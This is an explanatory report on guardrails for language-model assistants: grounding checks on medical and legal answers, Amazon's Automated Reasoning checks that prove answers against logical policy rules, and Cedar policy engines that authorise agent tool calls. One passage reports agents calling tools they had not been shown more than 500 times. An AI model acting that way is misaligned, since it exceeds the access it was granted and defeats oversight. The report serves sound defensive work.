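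In July 2024 Amazon claimed that its filter could catch more than 75% of hallucinations, according to BigDATAwire's *Amazon Expands Guardrails Feature for Bedrock* (2024). Without a false-block rate, a bank can't tell how many good answers the filter would block.

### Tests on clinical text

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, checked two summaries of the hospital stay for each of 100 patients, one written by a doctor and one by a language model. Their system splits both the summary and the patient's record into short statements, finds the parts of the record most relevant to each statement in the summary, and uses a model as a judge to decide whether the record supports it. One generated summary stated that a patient needed intubation because of worsening septic shock. The nurses' notes showed that the intubation was for a procedure, so the judge marked the statement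 as not supported.

Three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements. The system agreed with their consensus in up to 92.7% of cases, while the clinicians agreed with one another in at most 88.5%. Chung and colleagues suggest that the system does this task better than the average clinician, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a consensus removes individual slips and is therefore easier to match than one person's verdict. When at least one clinician had marked a statement as not supported, the clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time, so the labels are least reliable for the statements that a guardrail most needs to catch.

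*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that checks answers and corrects them. GPT-4o uses clinical guidelines to answer a medical question, then splits the answer into facts, typically about seven. For each fact, the system retrieves seven new passages. The model then marks the fact true or false and rewrites it if false, up to three times. Experts reviewed the results for 215 questions.

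| Question set | Miss rate for false facts | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to tune the system | 22% | 4% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 53% | 0% |
| Real cases from a hospital tumour board | 54% | 1% |
| Neurology | 48% | 0% |

The paper's headline detection rate of 80% is close to the result on only the first of the four sets, which the team used to choose the prompts. On the other three, the check missed about half of the false facts, although these rates are based on a small number of false facts. The check was still useful on the tumour board cases, where it improved half of the answers and made 7.5% worse.

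Published rates of unsupported statements vary too much for a hospital to use one as its own base rate. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from generated notes. Other studies of medical summaries report rates of up to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*.

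### Tests on legal answers

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) analysed eight systems that answer questions about the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and a national civil code in French. Each system combined one of four language models with either BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question, or E5, which compares vectors that represent meaning. All eight answered 317 benchmark questions, and six also answered 142 questions that a legal expert wrote separately. The table shows the percentage of those six systems' answers that contained at least one unsupported claim.

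| System | GDPR, benchmark | Civil code, benchmark | GDPR, expert | Civil code, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 45.8 | 42.3 | 40.8 |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 30.9 | 15.5 | 18.3 | 9.9 |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 20.1 | 8.3 | 22.5 | 33.8 |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 32.1 | 25.4 | 33.8 |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 20.1 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 36.2 | 22.0 | 18.3 | 25.4 |

Most of the faulty answers contained only one unsupported claim. GPT-5 with BM25 made about 18 claims per GDPR answer. Only 1.5% of those claims were unsupported, but a fifth of the answers contained at least one. The chance of an error grows with the number of claims in an answer, as it does with the number of rules in a policy.

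Das and colleagues conclude that the expert's questions reproduced the main trends. GPT models again mostly beat Llama, but the best system on the civil code benchmark went from 8.3% there to 33.8% on the expert's questions, so a law firm choosing a system on the benchmark alone would have been badly misled.

The lowest figures may also be too low. The study defines contradicted claims as a subset of unsupported ones, but for four of the eight systems on the civil code benchmark, it reports more answers with a contradicted claim than with an unsupported one. For GPT-5 with BM25, 16.6% of answers have a contradicted claim and 8.3% have an unsupported one. Das and colleagues leave expert review of the labels to future work.

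Some questions had a false premise, such as one that asked how the GDPR requires firms to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it doesn't. Among the expert's questions, those with a false premise had a higher rate of faulty answers than general research questions in ten of twelve comparisons.

### A faulty source or the wrong passage

An answer that repeats a bank's fee schedule from last year will pass a grounding check against that schedule. Adding the new schedule to the same library doesn't solve this if one document is enough to support a claim, as in *MiniCheck*, because the old schedule still supports it. The bank has to remove old versions or make the search filter by date.

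Even documents written by experts contain errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 notes that clinicians had written with transcripts of the same consultations. All 98 had material discrepancies, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. A source can also be accurate but incomplete. In *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026), a system added 4,703 claims to draft notes. None of these claims appeared in the clinicians' own notes, so the claims looked like fabrications when checked against those notes, but the transcripts supported 75% of them.

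The search can also return the wrong passage. If the bank's assistant answers an overdraft question from the rules on monthly account fees, and the check reads only that passage, the answer will look well grounded. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) tested combinations of search and language models on 100 expert questions about 4,876 passages of criminal law. The choice of embedding model, which turns text into vectors for the search, affected results most. Vladika and colleagues found that searching for new passages for each fact caught more errors, with fewer false alarms, than reusing the passages behind the original answer.

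Their system also accepted the user's question as a source, so that it wouldn't mark details of the patient's case as false. That makes sense when a doctor is describing a patient, but at the bank, a customer's statement that "I get two refunds a year" would count as support for a false answer.

### What an answer leaves out

Splitting an answer into claims and checking each one can't detect facts that the answer omits. RefChecker ignores omissions by design, but Fox and colleagues cite three human audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

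Fox and colleagues tested eight designs of model judge on 500 pairs of notes. In each pair, one note was intact and the other had a fact removed, added or altered. They counted how often the judge scored the flawed note lower, where 50% is chance. The rate was 79% to 94% when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% when one had been removed. Rewording the prompt or taking votes among judges didn't make detection usable.

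Reversing the comparison worked better. A model first lists the facts that the transcript establishes, then checks whether the note contains each one. When the model did this in separate steps, it caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. When a single prompt covered both steps, it caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Even the single prompt missed 63% of the notes with an omission, too many for a hospital to rely on it.

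People can write the list instead. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians named the key facts for each case, and several models voted on whether a summary included them. The models' votes matched a seven-physician panel's at least as well as a single expert's did. A hospital can't write a list for every note, but the bank has only a few refund rules. Its staff could require every general answer about refunds to mention the twelve-month limit, and a model could check each answer for it.

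Some checking prompts contain rules that let omissions pass. Under the prompt in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026), entries such as "Not documented" always pass because they make no claim about the patient. The entry "Allergies: not documented" would therefore pass even if the patient had mentioned a penicillin allergy.

### Inferences and arithmetic

A strict check also blocks true statements that no source passage contains. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, one summary gave a diagnosis of hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver disease, when the callers had mentioned only confusion and a history of cirrhosis. Raters labelled such inferences as hallucinations without reporting that they were inaccurate. The summaries also contained real errors of a similar kind,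 such as recording a drug as given when the doctor had only considered it.

Designers therefore have to decide how much inference to allow. The prompt in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* accepts "tachycardia" for a heart rate of 120, because the two are clinically equivalent, but rejects a plausible diagnosis that the conversation doesn't support. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) treats a change of certainty as a contradiction, which would catch the drug the doctor had only considered. AWS's default setting lowers the score for any inference, even a reasonable one, while its newer setting allows reasoning.

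Checking the answer for the customer whose last refund was seven months ago requires some inference. Her $35 fee doesn't qualify for a refund yet, but neither the policy nor her account record states this. A checker that reads one document at a time would find no support for the answer and block it. *MiniCheck* suggests joining the documents in such cases, but the model then has to compare dates as well as read. Chung and colleagues made such comparisons easier by converting every time in a patient's record into days and hours before discharge. The bank can go further by having ordinary code calculate the date of her next possible refund and add it to the source given to the checker.

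## Translating a policy into logic and proving that an answer follows

Once someone has written the refund rule as a formula, software can easily check that seven months is less than twelve. Automated Reasoning checks, part of Amazon's Bedrock service, apply this idea to whole policies. Language models translate the policy and each answer into logic. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then tests whether the answer follows from the policy. The solver is exact, but the translation can be wrong. In Amazon's own test, on rules that nobody had reviewed, the strictest setting approved 2% of the bad answers but only 15% of the good ones.

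### From a policy document to rules

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how the system works. It revises the paper of the same title by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), and nearly all of its authors work for AWS.

The system builds its rules once, before it checks any answers. It splits the policy document into passages, and a language model looks in each for statements that it can express as logic. Every concept becomes a variable with a type: true or false, a whole number, a decimal, or one value from a fixed list. The model writes the rules in SMT-LIB, a standard notation that puts each operator before the things it applies to. The invented bank's first clause could become

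`(=> (< monthsSinceLastRefund 12) (not feeQualifies))`

which means "if fewer than twelve months have passed since the last refund, the fee does not qualify". If a formula is malformed, the model sees the error and tries again. The system then combines the rules from all the passages and merges variables that appear to mean the same thing. One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

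Each variable also has a description in plain English. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls these descriptions the most important factor in translating accurately. A good description gives the unit and explains how to convert to it, for example from "two years" to 24 months. To write one for `monthsSinceLastRefund`, the bank would also have to decide when its twelve months begin.

To help people vet the rules, the system automatically warns them about unused variables and contradictory rules. Reviewers who don't read SMT-LIB can read the rules as English sentences, which the system builds from fixed templates so that no model can introduce errors. Reviewers can also write test questions and answers, each with the finding they expect, or judge scenarios that the solver generates from the rules. Generated scenarios involve no translation from English, so a wrong outcome must come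 from the rules.

### From an answer to a finding

When the assistant answers a customer, language models translate the conversation into premises *P*, the facts taken as given, and a conclusion *C*, the claim to test. The solver then checks whether *C* follows from *P* and the policy's rules *M* by looking for a situation in which *M* and *P* are true and *C* is false. If there is none, *C* follows.

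The main findings are below, where ⊨ means "entails", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

| Finding | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Translation Ambiguous | Too few translations agree | The system can't tell what the text claims |
| Impossible | *M* ⊨ ¬*P* | The stated facts contradict the rules |
| Invalid | *M* ∧ *P* ⊨ ¬*C* | The claim must be false |
| Valid | *M* ∧ *P* ⊨ *C* | The claim must be true |
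| Satisfiable | Neither *C* nor ¬*C* follows | The claim could be true or false |

Two other findings cover text that is too complex to process and text that the policy's variables can't express. The system tests the conditions in the order shown. The order matters because contradictory statements entail everything. If *P* contradicts the rules, both *C* and ¬*C* follow, so a system that tested for Valid first could "prove" any answer.

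To catch mistranslations, the system normally uses different models to make three translations, which the solver then compares. The confidence score for a pair of *P* and *C* is the share of translations that entail "if *P*, then *C*" without making *P* contradictory. If two models translate an answer as "the fee qualifies" and the third as "the fee does not qualify", the two versions score 2/3 and 1/3. Neither meets the default threshold of 3/3, so the system would report the finding as Translation Ambiguous.

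Suppose the bank checks "Your $35 fee qualifies for a refund" using only the chat. The premises are that the fee is $35 and that the account holder asked for a refund. The claim could be true or false under these premises, so the finding is Satisfiable, and the solver supplies a scenario for each case. If the conversation also states that her last refund was seven months ago, the finding is Invalid and cites the twelve-month rule. The bank has to include that fact in the conversation it submits because the check ignores text marked as a source document, according to AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*.

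All three refund clauses in the bank's policy are limits, so they can prove that a fee doesn't qualify but never that one does. Even for a customer whose last refund was fourteen months ago, "Your fee qualifies" would be Satisfiable. To get a Valid finding, the bank must add a rule that any fee meeting all three conditions qualifies.

A Valid finding also depends on its premises. If a customer writes that she has had no refund for two years, and the bank doesn't add her account history, the system can treat her statement as a fact. "Your fee qualifies" could then be found Valid even if it is false, because the solver has proved only that the answer follows from what she wrote.

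### A park ticket for $35.40

An and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented park's admission policy. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the resulting fee with credits, each worth $1 and costing $0.60, in batches of five. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A 10% tax applies to what the visitor spends.

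A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and a chatbot answers that she doesn't have enough. Without credits, the calculation is:

- low-season price: $50 × 0.75 = $37.50
- after the 40% discount: $22.50
- with the processing fee: $32.50
- with tax: $35.75

She is 35 cents short. With 15 credits, the result changes:

- after the 25% discount: $28.125
- with the processing fee: $38.125
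- 15 credits, which cost $9, leave $23.125 to pay in cash
- total spending: $32.125
- with tax: $35.3375

She can get in with six cents to spare. Fifteen credits is the only number that works, since ten would bring the total to about $37.54 and twenty would exceed half the fee.

The solver found both cases, so the answer "not enough" was Satisfiable. The premises don't mention whether she will use credits, and the claim is true only if she doesn't. Two Claude models from 2025, acting as judges, approved the answer. One didn't calculate the total and reasoned that credits couldn't help because they reduce the discount. This is one example that An and colleagues chose, and newer models may well solve it, but it shows that a solver is useful because it considers every combination the rules allow, while a model may reject one because it looks unpromising.

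### Results on 1,689 decisions

To test the check on a larger scale, An and colleagues used ConditionalQA, a public set of questions about policy documents in which many answers hold only under certain conditions. They kept 377 correct answers and made 172 bad ones by removing conditions, giving the wrong answer for the stated conditions, or combining contradictory answers. Another 14 questions had no answer in the documents. Each system judged all 563 examples three times, making 1,689 decisions. Nobody reviewed the rules the system extracted from the documents.

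The comparison included model judges and the document checks RefChecker, SelfCheckGPT and *MiniCheck*. It also included FACTS Grounding, a set of prompts for having a model judge whether a document supports an answer, and three other systems that use logic: LINC, Logic-LM and Proof of Thought. Only a Valid finding counted as approval by Automated Reasoning checks. The percentages of bad answers approved are miss rates.

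| Method | Bad answers approved, of 558 | Good answers approved, of 1,131 | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning, three translations agree | 10 (1.8%) | 169 (14.9%) | 99.4% |
| Automated Reasoning, two of three agree | 14 (2.5%) | 191 (16.9%) | 99.2% |
| Automated Reasoning, one translation | 27 (4.8%) | 317 (28.0%) | 98.4% |
| Three model judges, all agree | 30 (5.4%) | 366 (32.4%) | 98.2% |
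| Three model judges, two agree | 35 (6.3%) | 410 (36.3%) | 97.9% |
| One model judge | 35 (6.3%) | 400 (35.4%) | 97.9% |
| One model judge, extended reasoning | 49 (8.8%) | 622 (55.0%) | 97.1% |
| FACTS Grounding, by passage | 85 (15.2%) | 798 (70.6%) | 95.0% |
| FACTS Grounding, JSON | 92 (16.5%) | 797 (70.5%) | 94.6% |
| FACTS Grounding, whole response | 274 (49.1%) | 991 (87.6%) | 83.8% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 118 (21.1%) | 976 (86.3%) | 93.0% |
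| RefChecker | 137 (24.6%) | 860 (76.0%) | 91.9% |
| MiniCheck | 195 (34.9%) | 954 (84.4%) | 88.5% |
| LINC | 1 (0.2%) | 75 (6.6%) | 99.9% |
| Logic-LM | 33 (5.9%) | 210 (18.6%) | 98.0% |
| Proof of Thought | 189 (33.9%) | 817 (72.2%) | 88.8% |

Requiring three translations to agree, instead of using one, cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10 but also cut correct approvals almost in half. The document checks approved most of the good answers but missed 15% to 49% of the bad ones. This fits their difficulty with dropped conditions, which account for 56 of the 186 bad examples. LINC made only one wrong approval but reached no verdict in 696 decisions, compared with five for the strictest Automated Reasoning setting.

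There were only ten wrong approvals to compare, and they may come from as few as four examples because each system judged every example three times. An and colleagues also acknowledge that their artificial errors may not represent the mistakes language models really make. A model might misread a date or invent a requirement, and this test included few such mistakes.

### What "99%" counts

In logic, a sound method never proves anything false. An and colleagues use the word for something weaker: one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. With *b* for the base rate and *m* for the miss rate,

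soundness = 1 − *bm*

In this test the base rate *b* is 558/1,689, or 33%, and the miss rate *m* is 1.8%, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. A check that approves nothing has a miss rate of zero and therefore perfect soundness. A low base rate also raises soundness. If 0.5% of the bank's answers are violations, a check that approves everything has a soundness of 99.5%, above An and colleagues' target of 99%.

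The soundness score depends heavily on approving few answers. The judge with extended reasoning approved 622 good answers and 49 bad ones. If software discarded 73% of these approvals at random, about 169 good answers and 13 bad ones would remain, and soundness would rise from 97.1% to 99.2%. Automated Reasoning checks approved the same number of good answers and 10 bad ones, which is better than random discarding, but by much less than the original scores suggest.

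A bank also needs to know how often an approved answer is wrong. In the test, Automated Reasoning checks at the strictest setting approved 179 answers, of which about one in 18 was bad. When three judges had to agree, about one in 13 approved answers was bad. If the same miss and approval rates held at the bank's base rate of 0.5%, about one approved answer in 1,700 would be a violation with Automated Reasoning checks and one in 1,200 with the judges.

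Amazon, however, advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). The launch post, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), repeats the number without defining the measure. In the benchmark, the strictest setting detected 14.9% of correct responses, and 42.4% of its decisions were right. Only soundness reached 99%. The advertised figure is older than the paper and may come from another test, but a buyer shouldn't take it to mean that the check recognises 99% of correct responses.

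An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards a system for withholding approval, so they also report the share of good answers approved. They defend the trade-off by arguing that a false approval does more harm than a deferral. A chatbot that wrongly promises customers a loan at 0% interest can do widespread harm, whereas an unapproved answer can go back to the model for revision or to a member of staff.

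Whether this argument works for a firm depends on how the firm reviews answers now. If staff already review every answer, each reliable approval saves them work. If the assistant normally replies on its own, the check is much more disruptive. At the benchmark's rates, it would stop 49 of the 50 violations among the bank's 10,000 answers, but it would also hold back about 8,460 of the 9,950 good ones.

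### What human review changes

Reviewing the rules should help, and An and colleagues tested this on the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. They used 44 good answers or statements and 18 bad ones, drawn from the policy, a language model and three people. With the original rules, the check approved 11 of the good items (25%) and two of the bad ones. After people spent several hours correcting the rules, it approved 20 good items (45.5%) and no bad ones.

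The reviewers used some of the test items to correct the rules and held back only about a third, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions. The 18 bad items are also too few to establish a very low miss rate, because a check that missed 10% of bad answers would still catch all 18 about 15% of the time.

The review did show how translation goes wrong. The policy first rules out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated. It later lists exceptions, including passengers who were denied boarding. The system had turned both statements into rules without exceptions. When a test answer correctly stated that a passenger who was denied boarding could get a refund, the finding was Impossible, with the two conflicting rules listed. The invented bank would have the same problem if it decided to refund mistaken fees at any time but left its twelve-month rule unchanged.

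Other problems came from the English text. The policy offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether a passenger who still took the flight qualifies. A solver can't settle that, so someone who knows the airline's intention has to choose the interpretation.

AWS has since automated some of this work. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced one tool that changes the rules until they pass a customer's tests and another that rewrites descriptions to reduce ambiguous translations. A firm should still compare the changed rules with its policy, because a rule that passes every test can still be wrong in a case the tests don't cover.

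### Using a finding to correct the answer

A language model can use a finding to correct its answer. When the finding is Satisfiable, the solver's two scenarios show which missing fact determines whether the answer is right. At the bank, the model could change "Your fee qualifies" to "Your fee qualifies if you have had no refund in the past twelve months". With suitable rules, the revised answer could be Valid, but it is less helpful than looking up the customer's history and telling her that her fee doesn't qualify.

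An and colleagues tried this with policies from six businesses, after people had reviewed the rules. The share of Valid answers rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of revision. Within five rounds, 83% of answers originally judged Invalid and 69% of those judged Satisfiable became Valid, but only 25% of Translation Ambiguous answers and none of the Impossible ones did. Rewriting the answer usually can't fix the last two, because the policy's rules or variables need to change.

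The same check produced the feedback and graded the revised answers, so a rise in Valid findings doesn't prove that the answers became more accurate. The 14 unanswerable questions in ConditionalQA give some independent evidence. After up to ten revisions, Automated Reasoning checks approved an answer to one, a panel of three model judges approved answers to nine, and three looser checks approved answers to all 14. Repeated revision gives a bad answer more chances to pass, so it is safest with a check that rarely approves bad answers.

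### What a firm must handle itself

The check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, and each revision requires another check. It needs the complete answer, so it can't check text as the model writes it. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* also explains that the check works only in English and reports findings without blocking anything. The bank's own software has to determine how to act on those findings.

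For certain types of request, the service skips the check if a developer doesn't mark the text correctly, but still returns a normal response. The only sign that the check was skipped is a usage count of zero, which the bank should monitor.

A Valid finding covers only what the variables can express. In an AWS example, a student claims he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may still return Valid. It can list the parts it didn't translate, but the application has to read that list.

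AWS's integration guide suggests that if a policy can't express any part of an answer, the application may send the answer without this check or leave it to other filters. The benchmark counted such answers as unapproved, so a firm that sends them can't expect the same miss rate.

Some rules also don't suit this method. A requirement such as FINRA's "fair and balanced" standard could become a true-or-false variable, but a language model would have to choose its value when translating the answer, and the solver's proof would then depend on that choice. Rules with dates, amounts and conditions, such as eligibility for a refund or a mortgage, suit it much better.

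### Whether the translation keeps the meaning

A solver rejects malformed formulas, but it can't detect a well-formed formula that means something different from the English. Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, measured translation accuracy on FOLIO, a set of logical reasoning problems. Their fine-tuned small model produced a formula equivalent to the reference on 44% of first attempts. Given ten attempts, it produced at least one equivalent formula for 55% of the problems. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 16% on first attempts in a similar test. Larger models would probably do better.

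Hou and colleagues group a model's translations by logical meaning. They trust the largest group only if it clearly dominates, because the most common translation is less reliable when the alternatives are spread out. This finding supports Amazon's default of requiring all three translations to agree, but agreement doesn't reveal an error that all the models share.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, test a translation by reversing it:

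1. A model translates a rule into logic.
2. It translates the logic back into English without seeing the original rule.
3. It translates the new English into logic, and a solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

They applied this to 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the state's wildlife code, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Depending on the model and code, 45% to 67% of the rules passed at first. After a model identified and repaired the faulty step, 79% to 86% passed. GPT-5.2 usually identified the first translation as the faulty step, wherever the error was. When Claude did the diagnosis for GPT-5.2, the pass rates rose to 91% and 95%.

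Passing the solver's test doesn't prove that a translation is correct. If the first step drops "only when the account holder asks" from the bank's policy, the English in the second step will also lack the condition, so the final formula will match the first and the test will pass. A separate model compared the original rules with the reconstructed English and found a substantial difference in about 16% of the rules that passed. That comparison is imperfect too, but it found one in 29% of the rules that failed, so passing is some evidence of accuracy.

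The remaining failures often involved exceptions, nested conditions, and limits that depended on another fact. Amrollahi and colleagues also translated each rule separately, although statutes often define terms or create exceptions elsewhere. Firms' policies have the same features, as the Ryanair case showed.

Another test uses concrete examples. In *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, a model generates them and a solver checks the formula against them. For the bank, one example could be a $35 fee, a refund seven months ago and a request from someone other than the account holder. Another should change only the requester, so that a different reason for refusal doesn't conceal a missing condition. People who know the policy should write some of the examples, because a model that overlooked a condition may also fail to test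 it.

### Writing the verifiers in advance

Much of the uncertainty comes from translating each answer from prose into logic. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) reduces it by having a powerful model write a small program, called a verifier, for each policy rule before an assistant goes into service. One rule in the paper's tests allows a refund for a cancelled order only to the original payment source. The verifier for that rule compares the refund's destination with the original source before the refund goes through.

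A second version uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The model writes a formal specification of the policy, a verifier, and a proof that the verifier implements the specification. A person then needs to review only the specification. The proof does not guarantee that the specification matches the English policy.

At run time, software still has to extract the values a verifier needs. Bhat and colleagues found no extraction errors in 14,600 tool calls, where the values are in named fields. Ordinary prose has no such fields, so this result doesn't carry over to the bank's sentence about its refund. *LEANGUARD* (2026) also uses Lean to prove whether a tool call complies with a reviewed policy.

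The most striking result comes from a test of telecom customer service, in which a Qwen model's success rate rose from 32% to 88%. The policy's own rules account for only a small part of this:

| Source of the verifiers | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
| No verifiers | 32% |
| Written policy | 42% |
| Written policy and problems found in earlier runs | 71% |
| Both of these and the user's request | 88% |

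Some of the added rules fixed mismatches between the policy and the test. For example, the policy allowed the assistant to add at most 2 gigabytes of data, but the test required exactly 2. Learning from earlier runs is sensible for a firm, whose staff also follow unwritten rules, but it means the final result doesn't measure how well a written policy alone can control a model. In another test, vague safety guidelines led to verifiers that blocked some acceptable actions.

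### Rules in a prompt and answers after a proof

A system can extract formal rules without using a solver to check answers against them. In *VERAFI* ("Verified Agentic Financial Intelligence"), Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2025) used Automated Reasoning checks to create more than 80 rules for a financial assistant, such as the formula for a company's return on assets. They put the rules in the assistant's prompt but ran no proof on its answers, so the assistant could still ignore or misapply the rules.

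Factual correctness, as scored by a model judge, rose from 90.4% to 94.7% with the rules. Most of the system's improvement over a baseline of 52.4% came earlier, from giving the model a calculator, code execution and web search. The questions covered only four companies. For every search method in the paper, the share of questions with a relevant passage in the top three results is a multiple of 1/21. This suggests that the test had about 21 questions, in which case a gain of 4.3 points would be less than one question.

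An and colleagues also put extracted rules in a prompt. When three judges read the rules instead of the original document, their miss rate fell from 5.0% to 3.5%, but the share of good answers they approved also fell, from 29% to 25%. The rules seem to have made the judges more cautious. Their verdicts were still opinions, which nobody could recheck like a proof.

A language model can also introduce an error when it turns a solver's result into a reply, because the proof covers the formula's result but not the new sentence. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reports that, with neutral prompts, four of five open models always stated the solver's result correctly and the fifth reversed it in 4 of 240 cases. Misleading text beside the result made reversals much more common. Huang and Deng recommend having ordinary code report the conclusion. For a refund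 request, the bank's software can use the solver's result to choose between sentences that staff have already written.

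## Authorising an agent's actions at the tool call

The bank's assistant falsely promised a payment and then tried to make it. The payment is easier to stop than the promise because a tool call specifies one action from a fixed list, its arguments (here an account number and an amount) have set types, and the bank knows which customer is logged in.

Authorisation means deciding whether a user may perform an action. Ordinary software often uses a policy engine for this, a program that holds the rules and returns "allow" or "deny" for each request. A policy engine can enforce its rules on tool calls without error, but a call can satisfy every rule and still be wrong.

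### How a policy engine decides

Amazon added a policy engine to AgentCore, its service for running agents, and made it generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The engine works at a gateway between the agent and its tools. Firms can write its rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS designed for authorisation. A permit rule allows requests that meet its conditions, and a forbid rule blocks them. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the procedure for each request:

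1. If any forbid rule matches, deny the request.
2. Otherwise, if at least one permit rule matches, allow it.
3. Otherwise, deny it.

A Cedar engine with no rules denies everything. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the same request always gets the same answer. Cedar has no loops, so a decision can't run on indefinitely. Developers report that decisions typically take less than a millisecond, according to AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe*.

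The invented bank could permit refunds with this rule, in which the amount is in whole dollars and BANK-GATEWAY stands for the gateway's full identifier:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"FeeTools___refund_overdraft_fee",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"BANK-GATEWAY"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("account_number") &&
  principal.getTag("account_number") == context.input.accountNumber &&
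  context.input.amount > 0 &&
  context.input.amount <= 50
};
```

The first part of the permit rule names who is asking (the principal), the action and the gateway. The conditions require that the refund go to the logged-in customer's own account and be at most $50. They also set a lower limit, because a refund of −$500 might charge the customer. If the bank discovers a fault in its refund system, it can add a forbid rule for all refunds, which overrides this permit until someone removes the forbid rule.

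The gateway also uses the rules to decide which tools to show the model. When the agent requests a list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the engine would refuse whatever the arguments. If a visitor's login has no account number, for example, the refund tool is left off the list. The engine still has to check every call, because models sometimes call tools that aren't on their list. They did so more than 500 times in one experiment with customer-service agents, described below, although AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that a model can't try to call a tool it hasn't been shown.

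### Signed facts and supplied arguments

The bank's rule uses information from two sources. The customer's account number comes from an identity token, a small record that the login system signs when she logs in. Any change to the token invalidates the signature, so neither the model nor a misleading message in the conversation can alter her identity. Everything under `context.input` comes from the model. A rule can keep those arguments within limits, but it can verify them only by comparing them with other information. This rule compares the account number in the call with the one in the token.

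This rule fully enforces only the $50 limit. The token shows that the account holder is logged in, but not that she asked for a refund. The ban on investment advice concerns text, so it doesn't apply to this call.

The twelve-month clause needs the date of her last refund, which is in neither the token nor the call. The bank has three ways to supply it:

- The model could pass the date as an argument, but then a model that misread her history would also defeat the check.
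- The login system could put "refund available" in the token, but the token would still contain those words after a first refund in the same session.
- The refund service could look up the date in the bank's own records when it receives the call.

The third is the most reliable, although it moves one of the bank's rules from the policy engine into the refund service's code.

### What analysis of the rules can find

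A large firm may have hundreds of rules, written by different teams. Because Cedar is so restricted, software can turn each rule into a logical formula and search all possible requests for problems, without testing them one by one. AWS gives these examples:

| Problem | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | A permit requires the customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum | The rule never allows anything |
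| No real limit | A permit requires an order of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 | The rule allows every order |
| Conflict | One rule permits refunds under $100 to Gold customers; another forbids refunds under $500 to Gold and Platinum customers | No Gold customer can get a refund |
| Wider access | A discount excluded all limited editions; after an edit, it excludes them only in orders of more than 200 | An order of 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount |

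In the last example, the edit adds a condition that narrows an exception, so the discount applies to more orders. This is easy to miss because an added condition looks stricter. The analysis finds it by looking for a request that the new rules allow and the old ones deny.

AgentCore will not attach a set of rules if it detects such errors. It can also draft rules from an administrator's English description. A language model writes the rules in Cedar, and the service checks that the tools and arguments exist before running the analysis. AWS reports that this significantly improves the accuracy of the drafts but gives no figures.

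Like the solver that checks answers, this analysis can't verify that a formula matches what the bank meant. If someone types 500 instead of 50 in the bank's first refund rule, none of these checks would flag it, because the rule is consistent and has a real limit. If someone makes the same mistake in a later edit, the comparison will show that access has widened, and a reviewer has a chance to catch it.

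### What a perfect check requires

A policy engine can refuse every refund above $50 and allow every smaller one that meets the other conditions. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) examines when a check on text could be as exact.

Amer and colleagues model a policy as a set of forbidden texts. A guard is a program that receives a prompt and an output and always decides whether to block the output. An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. A policy is decidable if an algorithm can correctly determine, in a finite number of steps, whether any given text is forbidden. They prove that for a language model that can produce every finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

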